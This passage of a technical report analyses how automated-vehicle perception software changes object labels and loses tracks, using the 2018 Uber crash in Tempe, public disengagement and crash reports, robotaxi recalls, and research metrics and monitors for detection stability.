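In his email, Miller complained about how often the cars were damaged, how Uber trained and disciplined its operators, and how slowly it investigated incidents. The press accounts of the email don't mention changing labels, lost motion history or people crossing midblock. The email is good evidence that Uber was slow to examine its records, but it doesn't show that anyone had found this fault in them.

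Business Insider interviewed seven current and former Uber employees, who all said engineers knew at the time of the crash that the software had trouble recognising various objects, including pedestrians, or predicting their paths. One developer said "we all knew Perception was broken". Software team leaders heard about hundreds of problems every week, so a weakness in predicting pedestrians' paths could have been reported without standing out.

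The employees gave these accounts anonymously and after a death that may have changed how they remembered earlier problems. None of those quoted describes repeated label changes or a rule that discarded motion history. The article also mentions an email about mismanagement and working conditions that a lead safety driver sent to Meyhofer a couple of days before the crash. This may be a second-hand description of Miller's email, so it shouldn't count as a separate warning without more evidence.

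### What 50,000 passes can rule out

Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash without killing a pedestrian in this way. That sounds reassuring, but the limit it puts on the risk is loose. If each pass has the same probability p of such a death, the highest value of p that fits the record at 95 percent confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^50,000 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.00006, or about 6 deaths per 100,000 passes. If the true rate were any higher, a run of 50,000 passes without a death would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The route was 11.2 miles long, so even a rate of one death every 187,000 miles would be consistent with the record.

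The calculation also stops just before the fatal pass. Including that pass gives one death in about 50,000 passes, or 2 per 100,000, with a 95 percent range from about 0.05 to 11 per 100,000.

Both results depend on the assumption that every pass was an equal test of the same system, which is certainly wrong. Uber's original test cars were Ford Fusions, and the NTSB doesn't say how many of the passes used the newer Volvos. Operators had daily briefings on the latest testing or software upgrades, which suggests that the software changed often. The crash car's software version number began with 2018.071. If that means the 71st day of 2018, the version dates from March 12, six days before the crash. This is a guess, because the NTSB doesn't explain the numbering.

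Operators may also have been driving manually during some of the passes. The operator in the crash had spent 152 of her 234 driving hours (65 percent) in autonomous mode. The table shows the limit if that share applied to the fleet, and under other assumptions about which passes were relevant.

| Passes without such a death | Number | Highest death rate consistent with the record |
|---|---|---|
| All passes | 50,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
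| Autonomous passes, if they were 65 percent | 32,500 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Passes with the crash-night software, if there were 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 330 |
| Passes with someone crossing near the crash site, at a generous estimate | 350 | 1 in 120 |
| The same, after dark and with a bicycle, if there were 20 | 20 | 1 in 7 |

The estimate of 350 comes from a count that the city of Tempe made for the NTSB in June 2018. In 24 hours, 66 pedestrians used a 500-foot stretch of the road around the crash site, though a musical event nearby probably raised the number. Even if all of them crossed the northbound lanes, at about nine seconds each, someone would have been crossing for only ten minutes of the day, or 0.7 percent of the time. At that rate, someone would have been crossing during about 350 of 50,000 passes.

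There would have been more encounters along the rest of the route, but it is unclear how many. The NTSB says in one chapter that operators "routinely" encountered jaywalking pedestrians while the cars were driving themselves, and in another that they did so "occasionally".

The death rate is also a poor measure of how often the software failed, because operators were there to catch its failures. If they caught 99 of every 100 dangerous failures, the record would be consistent with up to 6 dangerous failures per 1,000 passes, and about 300 could have occurred before the crash.

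### Whether the fault was new, unnoticed or ignored

The history resets were very unlikely to be new, because they were part of the software's design. The earlier passes covered about 560,000 miles, so the software must have relabeled many moving objects. Still, this may have been the first time that a person the software never recognised crossed midblock on a collision course while the operator was looking away.

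The resets probably went unnoticed. Based on the published descriptions of Uber's tags, takeover entries and crash list, no one could have identified a reset from them without going back to the underlying data. If Uber kept the recordings, it had the evidence, but no one had marked it as a problem.

There is better evidence that Uber knew about, and discounted, the wider problem of predicting what pedestrians would do. Employees described that weakness to Business Insider. Uber trained its operators on a closed course, with motorised dummies, to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, though its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing there. The company evidently expected such crossings and relied on the operator to deal with them. According to the NTSB, Uber's internal audit after the crash recommended that the company consistently require the software to pass track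 and offline tests before road testing. This suggests that Uber had not always done so.

To find out, Uber could take recordings of earlier passes in which someone crossed midblock, run them through the software from the night of the crash, and count the label changes and resets. It could then check whether the software predicted each crossing early enough to brake. Uber could start with "critical" takeovers near pedestrians, but the sample would also need ordinary passes that nobody tagged, since the same fault could have occurred in those without creating danger. Replaying a takeover is a fair test only up to the moment the operator stepped in, because after that a human was controlling the car.

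The number of recordings needed is manageable. If the fault appeared in 1 of every 100 such encounters, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one instance. Uber had the tools by September 2018, when its newer software was ready for the crash simulation. In its reports, the NTSB doesn't mention any replay of an earlier pass or say whether Uber kept the recordings.

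## Searching public reports and recalls

Uber's recordings were private, but companies running automated cars have had to disclose some of their failures. California has collected reports since 2014 from companies testing on its roads, NHTSA collects crash reports from the whole country, and any company that recalls its software must describe the defect. Outsiders can search all these records for signs of unstable labels.

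Like Uber's own records, most public reports start with something a person could see, such as a driver taking over or a dented bumper. Whether they mention a label change depends on how thoroughly the company investigated the cause and how much of what it found it wrote down.

### Reading California's disengagement entries

Under the rules that applied until 2026, companies testing in California had to report each year when and where each disengagement occurred, who initiated it and what caused it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) provided no list of causes, so each company described them in its own words, often in a single phrase.

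A reader needs strict rules to search these entries for unstable perception. An entry should count as a wrong label only if it states both what the object was and how the car classified it. A lost track requires some sign that the car had been tracking the object and then stopped tracking it. A missed detection means the car never detected the object. Vaguer entries should stay uncoded, because a reader who guesses will tend to find the errors they were looking for.

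Few real entries pass these tests. The first three below come from Banerjee, Jha and colleagues' 2018 study of the early reports, *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*. The last is a 2018 entry quoted by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog.

| Entry | Code | What else might have happened |
|---|---|---|
| "The AV didn't see the lead vehicle" (Nissan, May 2016) | Missed detection, tentatively | The car detected the vehicle in some frames, or tracked it and then lost it |
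| "incorrect behavior prediction" (Waymo) | Uncoded | A label change altered the predicted path, or the prediction was wrong despite a steady label |
| "Disengage for a recklessly behaving road user" (Waymo, May 2016) | Uncoded | The other road user really was reckless, or the car misjudged an ordinary movement |
| "Disengage due to operator discomfort" | Uncoded | Almost anything |

Even the Nissan entry is only a tentative match. A test driver would say the car "didn't see" something if it failed to slow down, and the driver could not have known whether the software had been tracking the object a second earlier.

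Banerjee and colleagues also describe a collision at an intersection in Mountain View. A Waymo prototype decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop. The test driver took over as a precaution, and a car changing lanes behind the prototype hit it. The researchers say the reports attribute the disengagement to either a reckless road user or an incorrect prediction, but they blame the perception system for not keeping up with the scene. Because these explanations differ, a count of perception errors could include the takeover or leave it out.

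### What the studies counted

Several research groups have sorted these entries by cause. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, classified the reports for 2022 and 2023 and summarised two earlier studies. The table compares its figures with those of Banerjee and colleagues.

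| Reports from | Entries studied | Share attributed to perception | Categories closest to unstable labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2016 | 5,328 | 44% | Failure to recognise the outside environment correctly |
| 2014 to 2018 | 5,731, out of 159,840 | 21% | "Invalid object", "delayed perception" |
| 2021 | More than 2,500 | Not given separately | "Wrong object classification", "missed object" |
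| 2022 and 2023 | 14,617 | 17% | "Inaccurate object detection" |

The studies define perception differently, so the falling percentages are not evidence of progress. Banerjee and colleagues define it very broadly. They used a program that matched phrases in each entry against a dictionary of faults, and they counted sun glare and undetected construction zones as perception problems, along with undetected cyclists and pedestrians.

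Their 44 percent also seems to be based on far fewer than 5,328 entries. The published breakdown covers five companies, but the researchers set aside Tesla because nearly all its entries had no identifiable cause. The other four (Delphi, Nissan, Volkswagen and Waymo) filed 1,431 reports. Weighting each company's perception share by its number of reports gives about 43 percent, close to the published figure. The breakdown omits Mercedes-Benz, Bosch and Cruise, which together filed 3,711 reports.

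The study of 2014 to 2018 had to discard even more reports because two companies had filed about 147,000 that described every human takeover as "operator takeover", which left nothing to classify.

Khan and colleagues worked with newer and tidier data, but they found that companies often reuse the same wording. The 14,778 reports for 2022 and 2023 contained only 542 distinct descriptions, an average of about 27 reports for each. When the researchers used Google's Gemini Pro language model to sort the 2023 reports into their categories, its classifications matched those of the human reviewers for about 95 percent of reports, but for only 74 to 78 percent of distinct descriptions. The first figure is higher mostly because the descriptions that are easy to classify recur so often.

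A few companies also dominate the totals. Khan and colleagues name wrong predictions of other road users' behaviour or path as the most common cause, with 1,534 reports in 2022 and 1,980 in 2023. Another case like Tempe might appear in this category. However, Apple filed 5,982 reports in 2022, of which 25 percent concerned prediction, and 3,194 in 2023, of which 60 percent did. That is roughly 1,500 and 1,900 reports, or about 97 percent of the prediction total, so the apparent national pattern mostly reflects how Apple's test drivers filled in their forms.

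"Inaccurate object detection" accounts for 1,351 reports in 2022 and 333 in 2023. The category doesn't separate a wrong label from a missed object, and none of the study's 38 causes is a changing label or a lost track. Khan and colleagues summarise a hazard analysis that lists sensors "intermittently detecting" an object among a robotaxi's possible malfunctions, but that analysis was based on a design rather than on test drivers' reports.

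We can put rough limits on the number of reports that involved unstable labels. The count is zero if none of the detection or prediction reports involved them, and 1,684 + 3,514 = 5,198 if all of them did, or 36 percent of the reports with a known cause. This range is too wide to be useful, and it leaves out any label changes recorded under "motion planning issue".

### What the entries leave out

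Human drivers initiated about 86 percent of the disengagements in 2022 and 2023, often out of caution. They wrote their descriptions from their employers' prompts, which Khan and colleagues noticed had changed between the two years. Drivers who can't see the system's object labels, like Uber's operators, can't report that a label changed.

Companies also decided which disengagements to report. Waymo, for example, simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over and disregarded cases where nothing bad would have followed, according to Khan and colleagues. This is a reasonable way to find dangerous cases but a poor way to find a fault like Uber's, which would do no harm on most drives.

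The reports covered only testing on California's public roads. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) states that companies did not have to report disengagements in cars operating under a deployment permit, which is the permit for commercial service. A company's failures therefore became harder to find in these reports as it moved from testing to carrying paying passengers.

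### California's rules since April 2026

California has dropped disengagement reports. The change is part of a larger set of rules that also cover heavy trucks and traffic citations. The state announced the rules on April 28 in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed routine and precautionary takeovers with real failures.

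In their place, companies must report system failures, in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The last proposed text, which the California DMV (2026) published in January, requires monthly reports with the time, the coordinates and a plain-language description of the cause. It also requires companies to report these failures whatever their simulations predict, which would close the gap left by Waymo's practice.

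But a company might not regard a label change as a malfunction, and Uber's system did not log one as a failure in Tempe. The company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned even if a test driver had taken over in a similar situation and possibly prevented a death. The January text also had no category for perception errors, only "type of software issue". An earlier draft apparently listed "perception/data fusion discrepancy" among the causes of a disengagement, but the DMV seems to have removed that section when it abandoned disengagement reports.

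The new hard-braking reports come closer to recording a label. Under the January text, a company must report when a test car on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s. The report must include the type of object the system perceived and braked for, such as another vehicle, a vulnerable road user (a pedestrian or cyclist, for example), something on the road, or "no recognized object". It must also include the distance to the object and the closing speed.

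The report gives only one label at one moment. If the software had classified someone as a vehicle, then as unknown, then as a bicycle, and braked only after the last classification, the report would contain only "vulnerable road user". The thresholds also exclude the briefest errors. A car braking at 5 m/s² needs 0.6 seconds to lose 3 m/s, so if it brakes for a false conflict and releases the brakes after 0.2 seconds, the event isn't reported. A car that never brakes doesn't trigger a report either, and the car in Tempe didn't brake until the last moment.

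An outsider could still use the braking reports to look for suspicious places. The reports give coordinates to four decimal places, which is about 11 metres in latitude. If several cars from one company brake hard at the same spot, and the reports list a different type of object each time, the software may be classifying a fixed object inconsistently, such as a sign or a bent post. The spot could also just be a busy corner, so an outsider could use the reports only to decide which recordings to ask for.

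The January text allows the DMV to demand up to 30 seconds of information from before a system failure, including camera footage overlaid with the objects the car was tracking. Such footage could show the box around an object vanishing and returning, and perhaps the object's label. The footage would go to the DMV, and a member of the public might have to file a records request to see it. After a collision, the company must keep at least 30 seconds of sensor data for three years. An engineer could replay that data through the software, even if the company had not saved the original labels.

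These reporting duties were due to begin 120 days after the rules took effect, which would be August 26, 2026 if counted from the day of approval. There is little or no data to search yet.

### Federal crash reports

NHTSA's Standing General Order is broader because it covers every state and includes commercial robotaxis. The agency first issued it in 2021 and amended it for the third time in 2025. A company must report a crash if its system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash began. Under the current version, the report is due within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, if an airbag deploys, or if any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

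For automated driving systems, the order also covers some minor collisions. The company must report a crash within five days if a vehicle needs towing. It has until the middle of the following month to report a lesser crash that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage, and it must report damage below that amount in certain cases, such as when its car was the only vehicle involved. These requirements don't apply to Level 2 driver-assistance systems, so if a car on Tesla's Autopilot scrapes a parked van and nobody is hurt, Tesla doesn't have to report it. The federal data therefore lacks most of the small Level 2 collisions that might reveal a fault early.

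The order doesn't cover near misses for either kind of system, though it does cover a car that contributes to someone else's collision without touching anything.

The form has fields for the vehicle, the time and place, the road and weather, what the car hit, how it was moving and how badly anyone was hurt, but none for how the software labeled the object. NHTSA's reasoning about confidentiality supports this. With three exceptions, it considers the information on the form to be the kind widely available from police and crash databases, and police databases do not record what a car's software perceived.

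The three exceptions are fields a company can ask to keep confidential: the name of the automation version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. A company could report a label change only in the narrative, which is free text, and may withhold that narrative from the public. Consumer Reports (2026), which supports extending the reporting programme, told NHTSA in May that it remained concerned about these redactions because narratives help researchers understand how a crash happened. NHTSA says asking for confidentiality doesn't guarantee it and requests should be narrow.

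If the order had been in force in 2018, Uber would have had to report within five days that its car had struck a pedestrian at night in Tempe. A typical narrative would have described the car's speed, the pedestrian's direction and the damage. It would have included the label changes only if Uber had already found them and chosen to mention them.

NHTSA warns that more than one company may report the same crash, and that its charts can include the crash twice if there isn't enough information to match the reports.

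### Two recalls that began with minor collisions

Recalls are a better source because the company has to explain what was wrong. For automated cars, the remedy is usually new software, often installed before the public hears of the problem. Recalls of Cruise and Waymo cars in 2023 and 2024 show that a minor collision can expose a serious error in how software tracks other vehicles or predicts their movement.

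On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated city bus at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. Cruise recalled 300 cars the following month and told NHTSA that its software could inaccurately predict the movement of articulated vehicles.

Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, gave a fuller account in a company blog post. As the bus pulled out, the car detected both halves and identified the bus as one that could bend. The rear half then blocked the car's view of the front half. The software kept predicting the path of the hidden front half and treated the rear half as following it. When the rear half slowed down in plain view directly ahead, the software gave too much weight to its prediction and the car braked too late. Cruise updated the whole fleet within two days.

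Cruise's software kept an earlier estimate of something it could no longer detect and gave it more weight than a new measurement. This is not label instability, and in one respect it is the reverse of the Tempe failure, in which Uber's software discarded information about a person it could still detect.

Waymo's case is closer to Uber's. On December 11, 2023, in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backward and at an angle, so it stretched across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A driverless Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup too. The collisions caused minor damage and no injuries. Waymo finished installing a software fix in January 2024 and issued a recall covering 444 cars in February.

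According to Waymo, its software wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because of a persistent mismatch between the directions of the pickup and the tow truck. Waymo did not report any flickering labels or lost tracks, and "persistent" suggests that the car's perception of the pickup was stable, so a search for unstable labels would have missed this case. The software probably predicted motion on the assumption that a vehicle travels the way it is facing. If so, that assumption overrode evidence of where the pickup was actually going, much as Uber's lane goals did with Herzberg.

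The second collision makes it clear that the fault was repeatable, because two cars with the same software failed on the same pickup within minutes. After only one crash, an engineer might have blamed an odd coincidence of timing. The short gap between the collisions also shows how little time a fleet may have to learn from its first accident.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A much more serious crash, six months after the bus recall, is much better documented. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

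Cruise commissioned an analysis from Exponent, an engineering firm, and published it in January 2024 with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with regulators. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and the car was designed to pull over after a side impact if it could. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them.

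The dragging resulted mainly from a failed detection and a wrong inference about the crash. The case is more like Delray Beach than Tempe, because a brief detection that never becomes a track is a form of intermittent detection. A label change could not have erased any tracking history, because there was no longer a track. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they behave after a collision.

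The public learned about the detected legs only because the injuries were severe. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company needed to show that it understood what had happened. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out that the car had dragged someone across the road, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete reporting. Given that omission, we shouldn't expect crash narratives to mention a label that changed for a tenth of a second.

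### Robotaxi recalls and investigations since 2025

As in the bus and pickup cases, more recent recalls include a short explanation from the company but no perception log. The table covers the 2025 recalls related to perception or prediction.

| Recall | Vehicles | What happened | Fault | Related to unstable labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, early May 2025 | 270 | An empty robotaxi hit a car that had pulled up at the roadside in Las Vegas; no injuries | Software expected the car to keep moving into the road | Wrong prediction; no sign of label changes |
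| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers from 2022 to 2024; no injuries | Poor response to thin or hanging barriers | Possibly missed or late detection |
| Zoox, late May 2025 | 270 | An e-scooter rider collided with a robotaxi in San Francisco | Robotaxi could move while someone was very close after a collision | Possibly a lost track |

The Zoox crash in Las Vegas is the clearest case. The other car approached from a driveway at speed and then stopped, but the robotaxi had already steered based on a prediction that it would continue. The robotaxi's software had evidently detected and tracked the car, but it corrected the prediction too late for braking to prevent the crash.

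The e-scooter recall is the most relevant to this search. Zoox said the repair partly improved how its software tracks people near the vehicle, which suggests that the robotaxi could lose track of someone right beside it. This resembles the Cruise crash, although here the fault was discovered without a severe injury. Zoox did not publish a sequence of detections, so we can't tell whether the software lost track of the rider or tracked the rider and moved anyway.

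Waymo's barrier recall shows how late an outsider may learn of a problem. The collisions had begun by 2023, but a search of recalls that year would have found nothing about them. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, Waymo had repaired its fleet by the end of that year, and the recall came in May 2025.

These faults matter more now that fleets are larger. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. That was seven times as many as in the pickup recall less than two years earlier. The school-bus problem could have involved recognising the bus, reading its signals or deciding what to do, and the recall does not show which.

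Investigations can provide some detail before a recall, but it usually comes from the company. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said that its car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge from behind a stopped SUV, and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph. If that account is accurate, slow recognition is unlikely. To confirm it, an investigator would need the times and labels of the first detections.

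### What an empty search can prove

None of these public sources contains a clear report of a history reset like Uber's. They do describe related errors: a forecast that overrode the car's sensor data, a wrong assumption about direction, and a person the car briefly detected but never tracked. The lack of a clear report does not show that the rest of the industry avoided Uber's mistake.

An absence of entries supports that conclusion only as far as the fault, if it existed, would have produced entries. Suppose that a harmful label change leads to a takeover 1 time in 50, that the company reports 1 in 5 of those takeovers, and that 1 in 25 of the reports mentions the label. These figures are invented, but they are not obviously pessimistic. The chance that a given label change leaves a readable entry is then

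1/50 × 1/5 × 1/25 = 1/6,250

If that chance is q, a search that finds nothing rules out more than about 3/q events at 95 percent confidence. Here 3/q is 18,750, so a fleet could have had thousands of harmful label changes without any of them appearing in public records.

The calculation gives a better result for severe outcomes because q is much higher for them. If a robotaxi killed a pedestrian in the US, there would almost certainly be a crash report, an investigation and press coverage. Finding no report of such a death is therefore good evidence that none has happened, but we can infer little from it about how close the software has come to causing one.

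Recalls need separate treatment because a company files one only after deciding, or being pressed to accept, that it has a safety defect. If an engineer finds unstable labels and fixes them in a routine update, the company may never file a recall. A company with several recalls may be more willing to file them than a competitor with none. Cruise recalled its software over a 10 mph collision, and comparing recall counts would unfairly favor a company that had the same fault and did not disclose it.

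Finding a relevant report or recall is stronger evidence than finding none. The pickup recall proves that Waymo's software had a repeatable prediction error in December 2023. But showing that a fleet's object labels are stable requires counting how often they change on ordinary drives, including those without a takeover or collision.

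## Measuring instability in ordinary driving logs

Developers can find unstable labels without waiting for a collision or a takeover. A car's log can record every label the software gives every object, so a program can easily count the changes on drives where nothing went wrong. It is much harder to work out which changes could have hurt someone.

### Counting label changes and broken tracks

The simplest measure is label changes per track-second. If each track lasts T seconds and its label changes n times, the rate for a whole log is

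R = (sum of n over all tracks) / (sum of T over all tracks)

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition on in-car hardware, uses a related measure called the flip rate, which is the share of pairs of consecutive observations of the same sign in which the label changes. Multiplying the flip rate by the number of observations per second gives the label changes per second for that track.

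Broken tracks need separate counts, which depend on a list of the real objects in the recording. People usually compile that list by hand afterwards. An identity switch occurs each time a real object's track number differs from the last one it had. Fragmentation counts interruptions, so an object that the software follows in s separate stretches adds s − 1 to the total:

Identity switches = sum over real objects of (changes of track number)

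Fragmentations = sum over real objects of (s − 1)

Here is a short invented log:

| Object | Time tracked | Track number and labels | Label changes | Identity switches | Fragmentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with a pushchair | 4 s | 12: pedestrian, other, pedestrian | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Parked van | 10 s | 13: vehicle; missing for 0.3 s; 13: vehicle | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cyclist | 6 s | 14: bicycle; missing for 0.2 s; 15: pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 1 |
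| Distant sign | 4 s | 16: alternates between other and vehicle | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The label-change rate is R = 8 / 24 ≈ 0.33 per track-second. The sign accounts for six of the eight changes, although the car will never hit it. The cyclist's label also changed, but its count is zero because the new label came with a new track. Software that started a new track at every label change would look perfectly stable by this measure, so developers also need to count identity switches.

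The Tempe table yields only a minimum rate, because the NTSB gives no count of the alternations between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. By the earlier estimate, Elaine Herzberg's label changed at least seven times in the 5.2 seconds after the lidar first detected her, so

R ≥ 7 / 5.2 ≈ 1.3 changes per second

The true rate could be about twice that, but the harmless sign in the invented log changes labels 1.5 times per second, which is more than the Tempe minimum. If Herzberg's label had been logged ten times a second, seven changes would mean that it stayed the same between consecutive entries about 87 percent of the time, which sounds fairly stable.

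For software that resets an object's history when its label changes, the time since the last change is more informative, because the software can use only the motion history recorded since then. When Uber's software registered the emergency, the lidar had been detecting Herzberg for 4 seconds, but her label had just changed, so the usable history was zero. Before that, the usable history had never exceeded 1.1 seconds.

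### Scoring smaller errors in the boxes

A detection can also be unstable when the label and track number hold. The box around the object may jump sideways or change size, or the detector's confidence may rise and fall. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, proposed a score for this, the Stability Index. It compares the detector's boxes for one real object in two consecutive frames, after correcting for how the object really moved:

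SI = SI(confidence) × [SI(position) + SI(size) + SI(heading)] / 3

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The three box parts measure overlap, which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. For position, the calculation gives both boxes the same size and heading, so only their centres differ. If a box is L metres long and its centre jumps d metres along its length, the position score is (L − d) / (L + d). A 10-centimetre jump gives 0.96 for a 4.5-metre car but 0.78 for a pedestrian whose box is 0.8 metres long.

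The confidence part is

SI(confidence) = 1 − |c₁ − c₂| / (c₉₉ − c₀₁)

with a floor of zero. Here c₁ and c₂ are the confidence scores in the two frames, and c₉₉ and c₀₁ are the 99th and 1st percentiles of all the detector's scores. Suppose the confidence for the pedestrian drops from 0.8 to 0.5 and the percentiles are 0.9 apart. The confidence part is 0.67, and if the size and heading parts are both 0.90, the index is 0.67 × 0.86 ≈ 0.57.

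Wang and colleagues scored the stability of eleven detectors on Waymo's public driving data. On a scale of 0 to 100, scores ranged from 81 to 85 for vehicles and from 62 to 75 for pedestrians. Some of that gap probably comes from the size effect in the formula. In tests with one detector, stability fell with distance and rose with the number of laser points on the object.

The researchers' results for the eleven detectors show a correlation between stability and accuracy of about 0.83 for vehicles and 0.90 for pedestrians, although the researchers report no evident correlation. Accuracy is still an imperfect substitute for stability. The most accurate detector for vehicles was less stable than six of the others, and when the researchers trained one detector for consistency, its pedestrian stability rose from 68.4 to 73.1 while its accuracy fell from 69.5 to 67.8.

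The formula has no term for the label, so it can't replace a count of label changes. It also differs from the usual tracking score, MOTA (multiple object tracking accuracy), which combines identity switches with other errors:

MOTA = 1 − (missed detections + false detections + identity switches) / (real objects, summed over all frames)

A pedestrian who is visible for 10 seconds at ten frames a second adds 100 to that fraction's denominator. One identity switch would lower her track's score by only one percentage point, even if it erased her whole motion history.

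### Programs that flag likely errors

A developer with thousands of hours of recordings needs a program to find the suspicious moments. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) proposed model assertions, which are short checks that run on a model's output and flag results that are probably wrong. Each assertion they tested took fewer than 60 lines of code.

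The "flicker" rule flags objects that are detected intermittently. Within a time window chosen by the developer, an object may appear once or disappear once, but not both. A car that appears, vanishes and reappears within the window triggers a flag. A related rule, "appear", flags objects that are present too briefly. The same tool can check labels by flagging an object whose class differs between frames.

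The sensor-agreement rule projects the lidar's three-dimensional boxes onto the camera image and counts those that overlap no camera box. Any such box means that at least one of the two detectors is wrong. The published example checks in only one direction, so it would not flag a truck that the camera detected and the lidar missed. It also does not compare the boxes' labels.

To measure precision, the researchers took 50 random flags from each rule and checked by hand whether the model had really made an error.

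| Rule | Data | Real model errors among 50 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | Night-time street video | 48 (96%) |
| Appear | Night-time street video | 44 (88%) |
| Sensor agreement | nuScenes, a public set of lidar and camera recordings from cars | 49 (98%) |

With samples this small, the true precision of the flicker rule could be from about 86 to 99 percent. More importantly, the figures don't measure how many errors the rules missed, or whether the errors mattered to a driver. Some of the errors they caught had confidence scores as high as the 94th percentile of all the boxes, so a reviewer who looked only at uncertain detections would have overlooked them.

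The researchers did not run the flicker rule on the car data because nuScenes has only two labeled frames a second. At that rate, a gap lasting a tenth of a second would fall between frames four times out of five. The paper opens with a rule for objects that rapidly change class and cites the Tempe crash, but it reports separate precision figures only for label rules applied to faces in television news and to heart rhythms. All 50 sampled flags were correct in both. These results are encouraging, but a street at night contains far more ambiguous shapes than a news studio.

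A follow-up study shows how much precision depends on the task. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022), Kang, Arechiga and colleagues looked for objects that human labelers had missed entirely. They ran a detector over the same recordings and used a consistency rule to pick out likely omissions. Among the top ten candidates, the rule's precision was 32 to 39 percent on a public Lyft dataset and 49 to 71 percent on the researchers' own data, depending on how they ranked the candidates. Their tool, Fixy, which learns the normal sizes and speeds for each class, reached 69 percent on the Lyft data and 76 percent on their own.

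Fixy also found detector errors that the older rules had missed. After the researchers removed everything that the flicker, appear and overlapping-box rules had caught, 82 percent of Fixy's top ten candidates were real errors. Many were in tracks with no missing frames, where the boxes overlapped from one frame to the next but moved or changed size in an unlikely way. A flicker rule might also have missed the Tempe problem, because the sensors kept detecting Herzberg.

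The researchers also found errors in the human labels in 32 of the 46 Lyft scenes they searched. A count of identity switches based on such labels will probably miss some, because it excludes any object the labelers left out.

### Writing stability as a formal requirement

Instead of looking for typical errors, a developer can state exactly what stable perception means and let a program find every violation. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, cite the Tempe crash as a reason to do this. Their first requirement is that the software must give each new object a class within one second, and the class must then stay the same until the object disappears. In symbols, for a track i that begins at time t₀ and first has a class at time s,

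s ≤ t₀ + 1 second, and class(i, t) = class(i, s) for every later t while the track exists

They write such requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing. An earlier version, Timed Quality Temporal Logic (2018), can already express this requirement. The newer logic adds statements about space, such as a requirement that every three-dimensional box contain at least one lidar point.

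Their example is six frames from KITTI, a public driving dataset, processed with a detector called SqueezeDet. The detector labels someone a cyclist in the first two frames and a pedestrian in the third, which violates the requirement. All six frames fit within 0.2 seconds, so an engineer who read "within one second" as time for the label to settle would have passed the clip. A developer who writes the requirement as a formula has to choose between those readings.

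One violation in six frames is too little to estimate precision. Such a monitor is always right about whether the log breaks the rule, so precision would have to mean the share of violations that reveal a real problem. The monitor can also find errors in human labels, and it found some mismatches in KITTI's. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* applies the 2018 logic to two detectors, YOLO and SqueezeDet, and points out that such rules can be useful even without human labels.

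The Tempe log violates the requirement under either reading. Under the strict one, the first violation comes 4.2 seconds before impact, when the lidar's label changes from "other" to "vehicle". Under the looser one, which gives the label a second to settle, the first violation could come as early as 3.8 seconds before impact, when the label starts alternating. Both times are well before the last moment to brake, about 2.1 seconds before impact. But a consistently wrong label passes this test, so a monitor would have detected no violation if the software had labeled the pedestrian a bicycle the whole way across the road.

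The rule also relies on correct track numbers. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assigned them by hand in the KITTI example. In a real log the tracker assigns them, and if it starts a new track when the label changes, the log satisfies the rule despite the change. The researchers suggest instead matching objects whose boxes overlap between frames, which makes the formula more complicated.

*PerceMon* (2021) describes a tool that checks such rules as the data arrives, and tests it with the driving simulator CARLA. In principle, a car could use a tool like this to slow down as soon as a label became unstable. This would be practical only if violations were rare, or if the car could identify the ones that mattered.

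### Deciding where in the software to measure

Research from 2026 has extended these measures to other tasks, though mostly to signs, lanes and aerial images rather than people crossing a road. It still helps in deciding whether to count instability before or after the car's software smooths it.

*Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, treats flicker as a problem that can grow as it passes through the software. After one missed frame, the tracker may replace a confirmed track with a tentative one, which may need several detections before it appears in the output, leaving the planner without the object for several frames.

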